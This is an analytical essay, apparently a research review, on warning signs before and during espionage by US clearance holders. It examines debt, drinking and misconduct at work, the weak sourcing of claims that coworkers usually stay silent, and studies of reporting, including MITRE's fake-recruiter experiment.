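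Part of the gap probably comes from the coding rules. The guideline mainly covers people who fail to meet their obligations or spend beyond their means. Someone who is struggling desperately to keep up heavy payments might not match it, although a coder could reasonably record that person as having trouble with debt. David Boone, an Army sergeant who spied for the KGB, is a possible example. According to a case summary from DHRA, the Defense Department agency to which PERSEREC belongs, his former wife had garnished his pay, leaving him $250 a month. The garnishment meant he was paying what he owed, but he was clearly under financial pressure.

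The studies also cover different time periods, but this doesn't explain the gap. Herbig's table covers the six months before the first act, while Jaros and colleagues counted anything before the arrest, which for some people included years of spying. The longer period should have turned up more debt rather than less.

The difference in motives between the two samples explains more. Money was a motive for 40 of the 79 people with a known motive (51%) in the data of Jaros and colleagues, and for 136 of 209 (65%) in Herbig's. If everyone with debt trouble in Herbig's data also wanted money, then half of those who wanted money had debt trouble. The same rate would give 20 people in the data of Jaros and colleagues, close to the 21 they found. This calculation is rough, because some of the 21 matched the guideline for reasons other than debt. Still, much of the apparent disagreement could arise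 because a smaller share of the people in their sample were after money.

Missing information is the most serious problem for the conclusion about greed. Jaros and colleagues coded need and greed as a single motive, so they have no separate count of people motivated by greed. They inferred greed because they found few signs of debt. But they relied on public sources, which did not give the marital status of half their subjects and are unlikely to have included most people's credit card balances.

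In Herbig's data, debt trouble and reported greed can account for at most 104 of the 136 people with money as a motive. The coders therefore found neither in at least 32 people who wanted money. It would be wrong to assume that all of them were greedy or that they had hidden debts.

When the PERSEREC database held 150 people, money was the only or main motive for 84 of them, and coders had some information about why the person wanted it in 64 cases. Half of those 64 cases involved debt and one-fifth involved greed. This evidence may be somewhat biased toward debt, because unpaid bills leave court records and desperation makes a better defense at trial. On balance, the claim that spies who want money are greedy and not in debt is poorly supported, and it is safer to conclude that debt played a part in about half of the cases with known reasons.

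Need and greed are also hard to separate in a single person. Bruce Ott, a young airman, tried to sell documents to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco in 1986. His lawyer said he had turned to spying in desperation to escape his debts, which he had run up by overspending. According to a friend, Ott bounced checks, overused his credit cards and had his car repossessed.

Debt and grievance can also have the same source. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who volunteered to spy for the KGB, resented his 1987 transfer to the expensive New York office, where he felt he could not live comfortably on his pay. In Herbig's scheme, that one transfer could count as a move, a financial problem and a cause of disgruntlement. Adding these up would make it look as if Pitts had three separate problems.

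Clearance reviews are meant to find people under financial pressure, but they can also make debt more dangerous by giving people a reason to hide it. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop, had a failed marriage and debts he could not pay. In 1984 he was due for a routine reinvestigation, and he feared that investigators would discover the debts and take away his clearance, and that he would then lose his job. He offered documents on stealth aircraft technology to people he thought were Soviet agents, and the FBI caught him on his first attempt.

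For recruits, debt matters partly because recruiters look for it. In 1958 a Soviet agent stopped Nelson Drummond, a Navy clerk stationed in London, on his walk home from work. The agent already knew that Drummond was chronically in debt and offered him £250. Drummond spied for about five years. He had been in debt for some time before a recruiter found out and offered him money, and that approach was the new event that preceded his spying.

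### Drinking

In a group of 24 convicted spies, 11 had been heavy drinkers, seven had convictions for driving under the influence, and 16 had grown up with at least one parent who had an alcohol problem. Shaw and Sellers report that 20 of the 24 had difficulties with alcohol, but this appears to be a mistake. They cite a handbook for the officials who decide on clearances, and a later edition of that handbook describes the 20 only as people who drank, which means very little because most American adults drink.

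Eleven out of 24 (46%) is still a high share, but it comes from people who agreed to interviews in prison, and their answers combine drinking before the spying with drinking during it. Studies that rely on published sources give lower figures. Coders found immoderate drinking in 40 (27%) of the 150 people in the PERSEREC database in 2001. Jaros and colleagues found behavior that matched the alcohol guideline in 12 of their 83 cases (14%), and they found an alcohol-related incident at work in only one.

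Interviews reveal more private drinking than newspapers do. But the interviewers on Project Slammer, the government's study of imprisoned spies, did not see drinking as a reliable sign at work either. Fischer reports that they found spies often had a history of heavy drinking or drug use, but that this was not typical while they held a position of trust and might have come earlier or later. Ames, whose colleagues saw him drink for decades, may therefore be a misleading example.

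### The same troubles in people who never spy

These percentages don't measure how much a crisis raises the risk of espionage. Measuring that would require the same information about similar employees who did not spy, which neither PERSEREC study collected. The researchers who worked on the 150 cases said they could not tell whether problem behavior was more common among spies than among other people with clearances.

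Drinking is the easiest of these troubles to compare with the general population. In a US survey from 1997 to 2000, 16% of men reported at least moderate harm from their drinking in the previous year, such as problems with a spouse, a job, the police or their health. Among people aged 18 to 29, it was 26%. Jaros and colleagues' figure of 14% is no higher than either, even though nearly all of their subjects were men and more than a third were in their twenties when they began spying.

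The comparison is rough. People in the survey reported their own drinking, while researchers studying the spies could count only drinking that had become public, so the spies' true rate is probably higher than 14%. Employees with clearances may also drink less than the general population surveyed, because officials have screened them, while young soldiers and sailors may drink more. Spies may well drink more than their colleagues, but these figures fit the CIA Inspector General's view that drinking cannot predict espionage.

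Debt is probably also common among people who never spy, at least in the armed forces. Research on military families has found that personal finances are a constant problem among junior personnel, who also made up most of the people caught trying to sell secrets in the 1980s. A young sailor with an overdue car loan therefore resembles many other young sailors as well as many of those spies.

Fischer accepts that only a tiny fraction of people under severe stress would consider espionage, but still thinks a crisis puts an employee at much greater risk. The Slammer interviews support this view to some extent. In case after case, the interviewers saw a person whose judgment was already fragile and who turned to espionage to escape pain, anger or frustration. Several faced mounting debts or bankruptcy, and others craved professional recognition. But the project studied only cases of espionage,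 so it could not show how many equally troubled people had borrowed from a relative, changed jobs or waited for things to improve.

The interviewers' main conclusion was that agencies could have prevented much of the damage by helping vulnerable employees through a crisis. William Kampiles, the CIA trainee who sold the satellite manual, told them he wished someone from outside his office had sat him down, pointed out that he was doing badly and asked, "Is there anything that we can do to help?" A convicted spy has an interest in saying that help would have stopped him, and nobody has tested the claim. But unlike an investigation, an offer of help does no harm to the many employees in the same situation who would never have spied.

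## Behavior that could be seen at work

Coworkers and managers are more likely to notice conduct at work, such as arguments, broken rules or an interest in files unrelated to the job, than a divorce or an overdue loan, which can stay private for years. How useful a sign is depends on when it appears. If it appears before the person has decided to spy, a manager may be able to prevent the crime. If it appears during preparation, there may still be time to stop the first theft. Once the spying has begun, noticing a sign can only help end it sooner.

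The early signs also tend to be the vaguest. Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst who later worked for a defense contractor, often complained to coworkers and neighbors about his job and lack of recognition, according to Band and colleagues. Many people complain like this. He also searched a classified database for information he did not need for his work, and carried more than 20,000 pages out in a gym bag. These acts were much more suspicious, but by then he was already stealing. In August 2001 authorities arrested him at an airport near Washington as he was leaving for Zurich with the coded coordinates of missile sites in Iraq and China.

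Even good records can leave it unclear whether a sign appeared before or after the spying began. After a meeting with his Soviet contact, Aldrich Ames got so drunk at a CIA-FBI softball game that someone had to drive him home. He left behind his badge, some cryptic notes and a wallet containing identity documents in a false name. Band and colleagues date the game to the summer of 1984 or 1985. In the summer of 1984 he had not yet thought of spying, but by the summer of 1985 he had betrayed the CIA's most important Soviet sources.

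### Seventy-five reasons to refuse a clearance

Jaros and colleagues wanted to find points where the Defense Department could have stepped in before a theft. They started from the Adjudicative Guidelines because each guideline lists "disqualifying factors" that count against someone who wants a clearance. The guideline on alcohol, for example, separately lists drinking incidents at work, incidents elsewhere, and habitual or binge drinking that impairs judgment.

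The 13 guidelines contain 75 such factors. In the table below, a person counts under a guideline if their behavior before the arrest matched any one of its factors.

| Guideline | People (of 83) | Most common factor within it |
|---|---|---|
| Handling protected information | 83 (100%) | Broke the rules for protecting information (81) |
| Personal conduct | 82 (99%) | Broke a written commitment to the employer (80) |
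| Foreign preference | 73 (88%) | Acted to serve foreign interests against US security (71) |
| Foreign influence | 64 (77%) | Had risky contact with a foreign citizen or resident, not counting handlers (44) |
| Use of IT systems | 27 (33%) | Put classified information on an unauthorized system (22) |
| Criminal conduct | 25 (30%) | Faced an allegation of a crime or admitted one (24) |
| Allegiance to the United States | 21 (25%) | Associated or sympathized with saboteurs, spies or terrorists (20) |
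| Financial considerations | 21 (25%) | Could not or would not pay debts (9) |
| Psychological conditions | 18 (22%) | Behaved in an unstable, irresponsible or bizarre way (16) |
| Alcohol consumption | 12 (14%) | Drank habitually or in binges (9) |
| Drug involvement | 12 (14%) | Possessed illegal drugs (11) |
| Sexual behavior | 11 (13%) | Behaved in a way that invited coercion (8) |
| Outside activities | 6 (7%) | Worked for a foreign or security-related organization (6) |

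The guidelines at the top of the table mostly describe the crime itself, so they are less useful as warning signs than they look. Everyone in the dataset had taken Defense Department material without permission, which explains why 81 of the 83 had broken the rules for protecting information.

A single theft can also match many factors. Suppose an analyst takes a secret document home and gives it to a foreign official. The analyst has broken the rules for protecting information, stored it in an unauthorized place, disclosed it, behaved in an untrustworthy way, broken a written commitment, served a foreign interest and failed to report a foreign contact. These seven factors fall under four guidelines, and all are among the ten most common in the dataset.

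Jaros and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that once someone has matched factors like these, it is "likely too late to intervene." This is a little too pessimistic, because an early arrest can still prevent a lot of harm. Of the 79 people whose spying they could time, 47 continued for more than two years and 11 for more than ten. But a manager can't use document theft to find people who are about to start.

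Foreign influence is a partial exception. Leaving out ties to handlers, the coders counted 44 people with risky foreign contacts and 40 whose foreign connections created a possible conflict of interest. Many of these ties probably existed before the spying. However, they include ties to ordinary relatives, friends and business associates abroad, which are not wrongdoing, and at least 17 of the 83 people were naturalized citizens.

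### What remains without the crime

The researchers worded four of the 75 factors to exclude the theft itself, and the counts for these four are much lower. Fifteen people (18%) had a pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking, such as a history of performance problems, and 13 (16%) had a criminal record. Only one had a history of other security violations, and only one had a history of misusing computer systems. These last two factors count only incidents that damaged national security, so they exclude the unlocked safes and careless emails that make up most security violations in an ordinary office.

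Coworkers might also have seen other kinds of misconduct. Seven people were disruptive, violent or otherwise inappropriate at work, four remained careless with protected information after managers had counseled them, and one had an alcohol-related incident at work. Some of these people were probably also among the 15 with a pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking. Depending on the overlap, between 15 and 29 of the 83 people (18% to 35%) had a record of misconduct at work apart from the theft.

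This range probably understates how many misbehaved, since newspapers rarely learn about a warning from a supervisor. But it probably overstates how many misbehaved before they started stealing. Jaros and colleagues worked out when the theft began for nearly everyone, using dates such as the first unauthorized possession of material or the first contact with a recipient, but their published counts cover all behavior up to the arrest. An employee who became quarrelsome in his fifth year of spying would count the same as one who had always been quarrelsome.

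Drinking, drugs and money problems are among the most commonly cited indicators, but they appear near the bottom of the table. A manager who watched only for these problems would miss most of the known cases. The counts may be low partly because clearance reviews keep out many people with obvious problems, so they don't show that the government could safely stop asking about these things.

### Talk, interests and planning

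Jaros and colleagues got more useful results from their ten behavioral threat assessment variables. Of the 83 people, 65 (78%) matched at least one.

Only five of the ten variables behind that total describe something the person did. Four others concern life events, such as a demotion or a divorce, and one records that someone noticed concerning or changed behavior, without specifying the behavior. The published counts do not show how many of the 65 people matched at least one of the first five, but it could be as few as 21.

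The most striking of the five is talking about the theft. Twenty-one people (25%) did so before their arrest, with someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler. Ten told friends, nine told professional colleagues, three told relatives and three told people they knew online. Some told people in more than one of these groups. Unlike debt or drinking, such talk is rare among innocent employees, so it deserves a manager's attention even if the manager knows nothing else about the person. But only nine of the 83 people are known to have told a colleague, and this sign can't appear until the theft is at least planned.

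Twelve people (14%) showed what the researchers call concerning interests, such as surveillance technology or anti-government protests. These interests might appear before any decision to spy, but they are legal and common, and an interest in surveillance technology is part of the job for many people in intelligence work. Hindsight may also make such interests look more significant than they were.

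The remaining variables concern planning. Fifteen people (18%) planned the theft in ways that left some record, such as inventing cover stories or scouting dead drops, which are places where a spy hides material for a handler to collect. Sixteen (19%) made arrangements in case of arrest, such as getting a foreign passport. These preparations are good evidence of intent, but people normally hide them, and most take place outside the office.

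Nine of the 83 people (11%) sought a particular job in order to steal, and there was no evidence of this for the rest. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) gives a much lower figure. Of more than 200 convicted spies, all but Ana Montes appear to have joined the government without harmful intentions. Lang directed PERSEREC, so both figures come from the same organization.

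The difference is probably due largely to the definitions. Lang refers to a person's intentions on first joining the government. Jaros and colleagues also count later career choices, and their example is someone who refused promotions to keep access to classified information. A spy could therefore join with honest intentions and still fit their definition years later. By either count, most of these people changed after they were hired, so even a perfect background check at hiring would have found nothing wrong with their intentions.

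### Signs before and during the spying

Herbig separated at least some behavior by timing. Her coders looked for reports that a person had begun to act radically differently from usual. Of the 209 people, seven (3%) showed such a change only before spying, nine (4%) both before and during, and 13 (6%) only during. In total, 16 people (8%) showed it before they began.

Band and colleagues argue that a harmful act can temporarily satisfy the need behind it, which may explain the seven who changed only beforehand. Someone who was desperate about money or furious with an employer might calm down after acting. A manager could then take the improvement as a sign that the trouble had passed. Seven cases are far too few to test this idea.

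Unexplained affluence was more common. Other people reported it for 44 of the 209 (21%) during the spying. Spending beyond the person's means was the only evidence in 23 of these cases. In another 18, people reported the spending together with a new house, a new vehicle or both. In the last three, they reported only a new house or vehicle.

But 68% of spies who began since 1990 received no payment, so spending money from espionage could not have been a warning sign in most recent cases.

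The table below sorts the main findings by when each sign would usually appear. The placement is partly a judgment because the behavior in the smaller dataset has no published dates. Many people are in both datasets.

| Usual timing | Sign | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly before a decision to spy | Radically changed behavior before the spying | 16 of 209 (8%) |
| Possibly before a decision to spy | Dishonesty or rule-breaking apart from the theft | 15 of 83 (18%) |
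| Possibly before a decision to spy | Concerning interests | 12 of 83 (14%) |
| Possibly before a decision to spy | Disruptive, violent or inappropriate behavior at work | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| During preparation | Arrangements in case of arrest | 16 of 83 (19%) |
| During preparation | Planning the theft | 15 of 83 (18%) |
| During preparation | Seeking or keeping a job in order to steal | 9 of 83 (11%) |
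| During the spying | Keeping protected information at home or in another unauthorized place | 65 of 83 (78%) |
| During the spying | Improper efforts to get information without a need to know | 27 of 83 (33%) |
| During the spying | Talking about the theft to an outsider | 21 of 83 (25%) |
| During the spying | Unexplained affluence | 44 of 209 (21%) |
| During the spying | Radically changed behavior during the spying only | 13 of 209 (6%) |

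None of the signs that might come before a decision to spy appears in more than 18% of cases. These figures may understate how much there was to notice early on. Herbig looked for personal troubles in the six months before the spying, but the spying often lasted for years, which gave other people much longer to notice something. Investigators also have more reason to reconstruct the period of the crime than the months before it.

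Government lists of indicators also tend to describe the later period. Herbig quotes three signs of espionage from a 2010 Army regulation: unreported contact with foreign officials outside a person's duties, attempts to get information without a need to know, and unexplained affluence. The first two could occur during preparation, but all three are most likely once spying has begun. Such a list can help catch a spy, but it is less useful to a manager who hopes to keep a troubled employee from becoming one.

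Of these signs, improper efforts to get information are probably the most useful at work, because they may come before the material is lost and often leave traces on computer systems. These efforts still need interpretation, since, as Lang points out, an employee who tries to open files outside his duties may be a thief or may be eager to learn about the rest of the organization.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

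Writers on insider threats often repeat a much higher figure, that 80% of insiders had caused concern before they acted. If this were true of spies, most would have been visible in advance.

The figure comes from *Insider Threat Study* by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University on computer sabotage. The researchers examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders set out to harm an organization or a particular person. They left out cases motivated mainly by financial gain or the theft of information or property, which would exclude most espionage. Private companies made up 82% of the affected organizations.

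In one typical case, a system administrator at a defense manufacturer was angry about his reduced role. He moved the company's critical software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his coworkers, a program he had hidden on the server deleted the software, causing more than $10 million in damage.

Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the insiders had come to someone's attention for concerning or inappropriate behavior, such as lateness, truancy, arguments with coworkers and poor work. In 97% of those cases someone at the workplace noticed, and in 74% the behavior had consequences for the insider. Two other figures that Shaw and Sellers cite, 37% for noticeable planning and 31% for plans that other people knew about, also match this study, so they seem to describe saboteurs in several industries,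 although they are usually presented as describing attacks on financial companies.

The claim changed as other people repeated it. Band and colleagues repeated the 80% figure in their comparison of sabotage with espionage, but added security violations and preparations for the attack to the list of behaviors. These additions make the behavior sound more closely related to spying than lateness and poor work alone would.

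A blog post by Veriato, a company that sells employee-monitoring software, contains a more distorted version. It quotes an infographic from the consulting firm Deloitte, which states that in 97% of cases "studied by Stanford University" supervisors had flagged the employee and the organization had failed to follow up. It also states that 92% of cases followed a negative event at work. Both numbers match the sabotage study, so the infographic is probably a garbled account of it. In the original, the 97% is a share of the 80%, or about 78% of all cases. The university was Carnegie Mellon, and most of the employers had responded to the behavior in some way.

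Saboteurs are a poor guide to spies because they have much less reason to behave well. By the time of the attack, 59% of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organization, and nearly half of those had been fired. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. A former employee can attack with a hidden password, but a spy usually needs to keep the job to get secrets, and a quiet employee with good evaluations attracts less scrutiny. Some spies, such as Ames, misbehave despite the risk.

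Some evidence suggests that spies also show concerning behavior. Band and colleagues found it in all nine of their espionage cases, compared with 90% of their 30 sabotage cases. However, they counted behavior during the spying as well as before it, so even a spy whose only misconduct was the spying itself could qualify.

The case of Michael Peri, one of their examples, shows that there may be little for coworkers to notice. He was an Army signals specialist who fled to East Germany with a laptop and military secrets, then came back less than two weeks later and pleaded guilty. He felt overworked and was terrified of public speaking, and he took the material the day before he was due to give a presentation for a "Soldier of the Month" award. His peers and supervisors did not know how frightened or unhappy he was, and the award suggests that they thought well of him.

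Jaros and colleagues found that someone had noticed concerning or changed behavior before the arrest for 39% of people who took Defense Department material. This is the closest comparable figure to the 80% in the sabotage study. Some of the gap must come from the sources, because Keeney and colleagues had investigative reports and interviewed representatives of 25 companies, while the 39% is based on public records that leave out much of what happens in an office. The true share for spies is therefore probably higher than 39%, but the sabotage study is no reason to put it at 80%.

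## What coworkers and relatives noticed, and what they reported

Jaros and colleagues provide the best count of how often other people noticed something wrong and whether they reported it. In 32 of their 83 cases (39%), someone noticed concerning or changed behavior before the arrest. Someone reported it in 23 of those cases, and the researchers found no evidence of a report in the other nine. Preliminary figures from 2018 on 45 cases are similar, with someone noticing in 20 (44%) and reporting in 15. The two counts probably include many of the same people, so the earlier one is not an independent check.

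When someone noticed, a report usually followed (72% of those cases). Someone noticed and apparently said nothing in only 11% of all 83 cases. In the remaining 51 cases (61%), there is no record that anyone noticed.

The true rate of silence is probably higher, because a report usually leaves a record, such as a complaint, an inquiry or a paragraph in the court papers, while a coworker's unreported suspicion comes to light only if he later admits it to an investigator or a journalist. Some of the 51 blank cases must therefore involve people who saw something and kept quiet. If 15 of them did, silence would have been more common than reporting.

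The dataset also covers only people who were caught and convicted. Reports help catch spies, so cases that someone reported are more likely to be in it. Jaros and colleagues counted cases rather than witnesses, so if ten coworkers notice something and one reports it, the case counts as reported even though the other nine said nothing.

An agency that ignored a tip has little reason to publicize it, so some of the nine apparently silent witnesses may have spoken up.

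The published counts also do not show in how many cases other people had something to report, because they leave out the overlap between the 21 people who talked to an outsider about the theft and the 32 whose behavior someone noticed. The share is between 39% of cases, if all 21 are among the 32, and 64%, if none are.

### The claim that coworkers usually stay silent

Government training material is bleaker. The Defense Security Service's undated pamphlet *Insider Threat* says that "in most cases" coworkers admit they noticed questionable activities but failed to report them because they did not recognize the pattern, did not want to get involved and did not want to cause problems for a colleague. DCSA, which replaced the Defense Security Service, kept the claim almost unchanged (DCSA 2021). Neither version cites a source.

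For the claim to hold in the 83 cases, coworkers would have had to notice something and keep quiet in at least 42. The records show at most nine such cases, and some of the witnesses in those nine may have been relatives or friends. At least 33 more would have to be among the 51 cases where the record is blank, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

The closest thing to a source is a statement by the Stilwell Commission, the 1985 review that led to the founding of PERSEREC. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) recounts the commission's finding that in "virtually every recent espionage case" a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have affected the spy's access if anyone had recognized and reported it. But the finding is about supervisors, not coworkers, and about conduct that looked important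 afterward. The commission did not claim that anyone had admitted to a suspicion at the time.

Project Slammer, the government's interviews with imprisoned spies, is another candidate, because the interviewers also spoke with people who had known the spies. According to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, they interviewed 45 spies, for an average of 14 hours each, and 38 relatives, coworkers and other people close to 26 of the spies. (MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.) "Most cases" would mean at least 23 of the 45, so coworkers would have had to admit that they had stayed silent in at least 23 of the 26 cases where the interviewers spoke to anyone besides the spy. This is very unlikely, since some of the 38 were relatives.

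Other training material relies on examples. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Insider Threat Awareness*, an official course, opens with three insiders whose coworkers saw them act suspiciously and "almost without exception" said little. One of the three, John Robert Neumann, was a former employee who shot and killed five people at a Florida company in 2017, not a spy. Because the three cases were chosen to make a point, they cannot show what usually happens.

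The claim therefore appears to have no published source. A weaker version is easier to defend. *Clearance Holders' Reporting Responsibilities*, a guide on Military.com, states only that decisions about whether to report colleagues "have played a significant role" in counterintelligence successes and failures. The cases of John Walker, Jonathan Pollard and Robert Hanssen all fit that description.

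### Who tells investigators anything

The pamphlets are probably right that coworkers are a poor source of information, regardless of how often they kept quiet in spy cases. People with clearances go through periodic reinvestigations, in which an investigator asks others about them directly. Wood and Marshall-Mies cite a review of 4,721 of these reinvestigations at four agencies. Depending on the agency, interviews with coworkers produced relevant information in only 1% to 3% of the cases that included them, compared with 2% to 5% for supervisors and 16% to 29% for former spouses.

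These figures do not show how often coworkers withhold what they know, because most people with clearances have no serious problem to report. One explanation for the gap between coworkers and former spouses is that former spouses know about money, drinking and absences that a colleague never sees, and may have less reason to protect the person. But investigators interviewed former spouses in very few cases, and some may have exaggerated out of bitterness.

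A survey of federal employees in 1992 comes closer to measuring silence, because it asked people what they had seen as well as what they had reported. Of the 13,432 respondents, fewer than 4% had seen any of four serious kinds of misconduct in the previous year:

| What the employee saw | People who saw it | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone exploiting a government post for private gain | 281 | 35% |
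| Someone stealing government property | 140 | 37% |
| Someone stealing government money | 47 | 53% |
| Someone taking a bribe or kickback | 23 | 78% |

Telling a friend, relative or coworker did not count as reporting. The pattern suggests that people report more often when an act is plainly serious, although only 23 people had seen a bribe. None of these acts is espionage, and there is good reason to expect lower reporting rates for the usual warning signs of espionage, because a bribe is obviously a crime but a colleague's debts or drinking may have nothing to do with security.

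The same survey also asked about fraud and waste more broadly. Two-fifths of the people who had reported such problems said they had then suffered retaliation or been threatened with it, so fear of reporting is not irrational.

### Why people keep quiet

To find out why reports were so rare, Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 federal agencies, half of them in the Defense Department. They also held six focus groups, with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees, at two military installations and an intelligence agency.

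Almost everyone accepted the duty to report. Supervisors said they would report foreign contacts, security violations, unexplained wealth or threats of violence. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble or emotional problems, although the rules covered those too. One supervisor guessed that for every such case reported, 100 went unreported.

When coworkers did not report these problems, it was mainly because they could not see what the problems had to do with national security. The rules required people to report information with "potentially serious security significance" but did not explain what that meant. One employee described a colleague who reeked of alcohol in the elevator. Everyone knew, and he had been disciplined, but people considered the drinking a personal matter.

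They also feared what would happen to the colleague. The personnel department could respond to a drinking problem in several ways, but an employee reported to the security office might lose a clearance and therefore a job. "With Security, it's the death penalty!" one supervisor joked. Many supervisors preferred to counsel the employee themselves and keep watch.

Others doubted that a report would do any good or stay secret. Employees said that colleagues somehow found out who had reported them, and that senior people escaped punishment for things that got junior staff fired. The security office rarely told anyone the outcome of a report. One supervisor forced herself to tell an investigator that a woman she worked with should not hold a clearance. The investigators dismissed her concern, and soon afterward the woman had a nervous breakdown. The supervisor said she would think two or three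 times before reporting a concern again.

Two scholars who reviewed the wider research for the project disagreed about how much reporting could increase. Theodore Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood not to inform on their peers, and that no directive will overcome this for behavior as common as heavy drinking. He also doubted the theory behind the rules, because decades of research had shown that a person can behave badly in one situation and well in another. Robert Giacalone also expected few reports, but thought that clear rules, training, protection for those who report and trust in management could raise the number slightly.

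The focus groups fit both views. Participants' comments about loyalty support Sarbin, but many of their complaints were about vague rules and a lack of feedback, which an agency can fix. However, security staff at each site chose whom to invite, and participants were mostly describing what they would do rather than what they had done. People tend to overstate their willingness to report. In a separate opinion survey, four-fifths of the public said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, about half of them immediately and the rest only if the person ignored a request to stop.

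### A shorter list

Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended asking people to report only behavior that clearly threatens national security. PERSEREC produced a list of such behaviors in 2005, in *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, by Wood, Crawford and Lang. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia*, a collection of guidance for employers, describes the listed behaviors as serious ones that "require little or no speculation."

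A list like this removes one of the main reasons coworkers stay silent, because nobody has to decide whether a colleague's divorce is a security matter. But behavior that people can report without making a judgment usually appears late, after problems such as debt or a grievance that do require one.

Wood and Marshall-Mies wanted supervisors to deal with those problems by sending troubled employees to counseling and other assistance, not to the security office. This is sensible because supervisors don't have to treat an unhappy employee as a possible spy. Like William Kampiles, Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany, wished someone had stepped in. He said in prison that if someone had told his supervisor he was not coping, that would have stopped him, "at least for a while."

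Later material did not always separate the two kinds of behavior. The Defense Security Service's pamphlet lists depression and "stress in personal life" as indicators alongside concrete acts, such as removing classification markings from documents. An employee who reads it has much the same problem as the people in the focus groups.

It is hard to tell whether the shorter list led to more reports, because there was no earlier figure to compare with. None of the 20 agencies kept data on how well its reporting channels worked, so Wood and Marshall-Mies asked for a tracking system and a regular survey.

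### Reports that officials did not pass on

A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, looked at serious events that the Defense Department already had on file somewhere. They checked whether each one also appeared in the database that officials used for decisions about clearances, as the rules required. Most did not:

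| Event already on file | Share missing from the clearance database |
|---|---|
| Positive drug test | 91–98% |
| Arrest | 86–93% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 82–92% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 81–99% |
| Criminal investigation by the Army | 66–73% |

The ranges depend on how strictly the researchers matched the records. For most events, they counted a match only if the entry fell under a relevant heading of the Adjudicative Guidelines and within one, two or six months of the event. A drug test that an official entered late or under the wrong heading would therefore count as missing. Even so, the lowest figure in the table is about two-thirds.

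These figures show commanders or security managers failing to pass on or record information they already had, not how often coworkers stay silent. The military laboratory sends a positive drug test to the person's commanders within six days, so nobody had to inform on a friend. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended feeding such records into the clearance database automatically. This would help with arrests and drug tests, but not with a coworker's impression that someone has changed.

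In the same year, PERSEREC published a study of why supervisors fail to report, based on earlier research and interviews with experts. The experts wanted clearer policy, training built around realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Wood and Marshall-Mies had heard nearly the same requests 16 years earlier, so the problem apparently persisted for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Some experts also said that supervisors faced too few consequences for failing to report.

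The study's researchers also considered British forms on which supervisors assess their employees. They thought the forms were a good model for people in high-risk jobs but unsuitable for use with everyone who has a clearance. PERSEREC (2020) then built a prototype web application that guides supervisors through 18 concerning behaviors, such as conflicts with coworkers and abrupt changes in appearance, and directs them to sources of help.

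### A fake recruiter on LinkedIn

In 2020, MITRE's psychologists tested what employees actually do, rather than what they say about themselves in surveys and focus groups. According to MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, they picked 300 employees at random from a medium-sized company in the Washington area and sent them LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. They planned to send each person three messages modeled on real ones that foreign adversaries had used, each going clearly further than the last.

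No more than 39% of the employees reported the approach. A later MITRE paper gives the figure as 35%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but on either figure most people did not report it. (The resemblance to the 39% in the study by Jaros and colleagues is a coincidence. Their figure is the share of cases in which someone noticed a thief's behavior, not the share of people who reported something.)

This rate is low, given that the recruiter should have been easy to report. The recruiter was a stranger, so employees were not protecting a colleague, and reporting could not get a friend fired. Reports about a coworker would probably be even rarer. However, many people ignore messages from recruiters or rarely open LinkedIn, so some of the employees may not have read all three messages.

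The psychologists then invited both reporters and non-reporters to a one-hour interview with a 109-item questionnaire. They used the answers to examine the usual explanations for not reporting, including distrust of the reporting system, worries about anonymity, fear of retaliation and low expectations of the security office. The two groups differed in their attitudes, intentions and behavior, but MITRE did not identify in its public summary which explanations the answers supported, so the experiment is much better evidence of how often people report than of why they don't.

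MITRE researchers later tested whether training could raise the rate, in *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024). Elicitation means drawing sensitive information out of someone through seemingly ordinary conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 72 MITRE employees to two groups. One group read security slides, while the other read the same material and then spent five weeks practicing on test messages and getting feedback.

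The researchers then told everyone the study was over but kept sending test messages for another 12 months. Employees who had only read the slides reported 31.0% of the malicious messages, compared with 54.7% for those who had practiced. The difference lasted the whole year. Employees who had worked there longer reported fewer malicious messages than newer ones.

Practice also made people report more harmless messages, such as an invitation to join a research network, with the rate rising from 8.5% to 18.2%. The practice group scored higher on a standard measure of how well people tell a signal from noise, at 1.39 against 1.02. But the researchers first scaled the two reporting rates by the share of test messages of each kind, which is unusual. Without that step, the group averages give about 1.03 against 0.88. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a greater readiness to report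 anything rather than better judgment. Practice may still be worthwhile if the security office can handle the extra reports.

The slides-only group replied to just 3.9% of the malicious messages, and the practice group to 1.3%. Most people who didn't report an approach had ignored it, which protects them but leaves the security office unaware that someone is approaching staff.

### John Walker's former wife

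Barbara Walker knew for most of John Walker's career as a spy that he was selling Navy secrets to the Soviet Union. She found evidence of it in the late 1960s, soon after he began, and they divorced in 1976. She did not tell the FBI until November 1984.

An FBI agent in Massachusetts interviewed John Walker's ex-wife, Barbara, at her home. She had been drinking, she was plainly bitter about the marriage, and much of what she described was years old. The agent did not think her story was worth pursuing, and his report stayed in a file for months before a colleague read it and sent it to the FBI office in Norfolk, Virginia, where John Walker lived. The Walkers' daughter Laura then told the FBI that her father had tried to recruit her while she was in the Army. Agents tapped his telephone and arrested him in May 1985.

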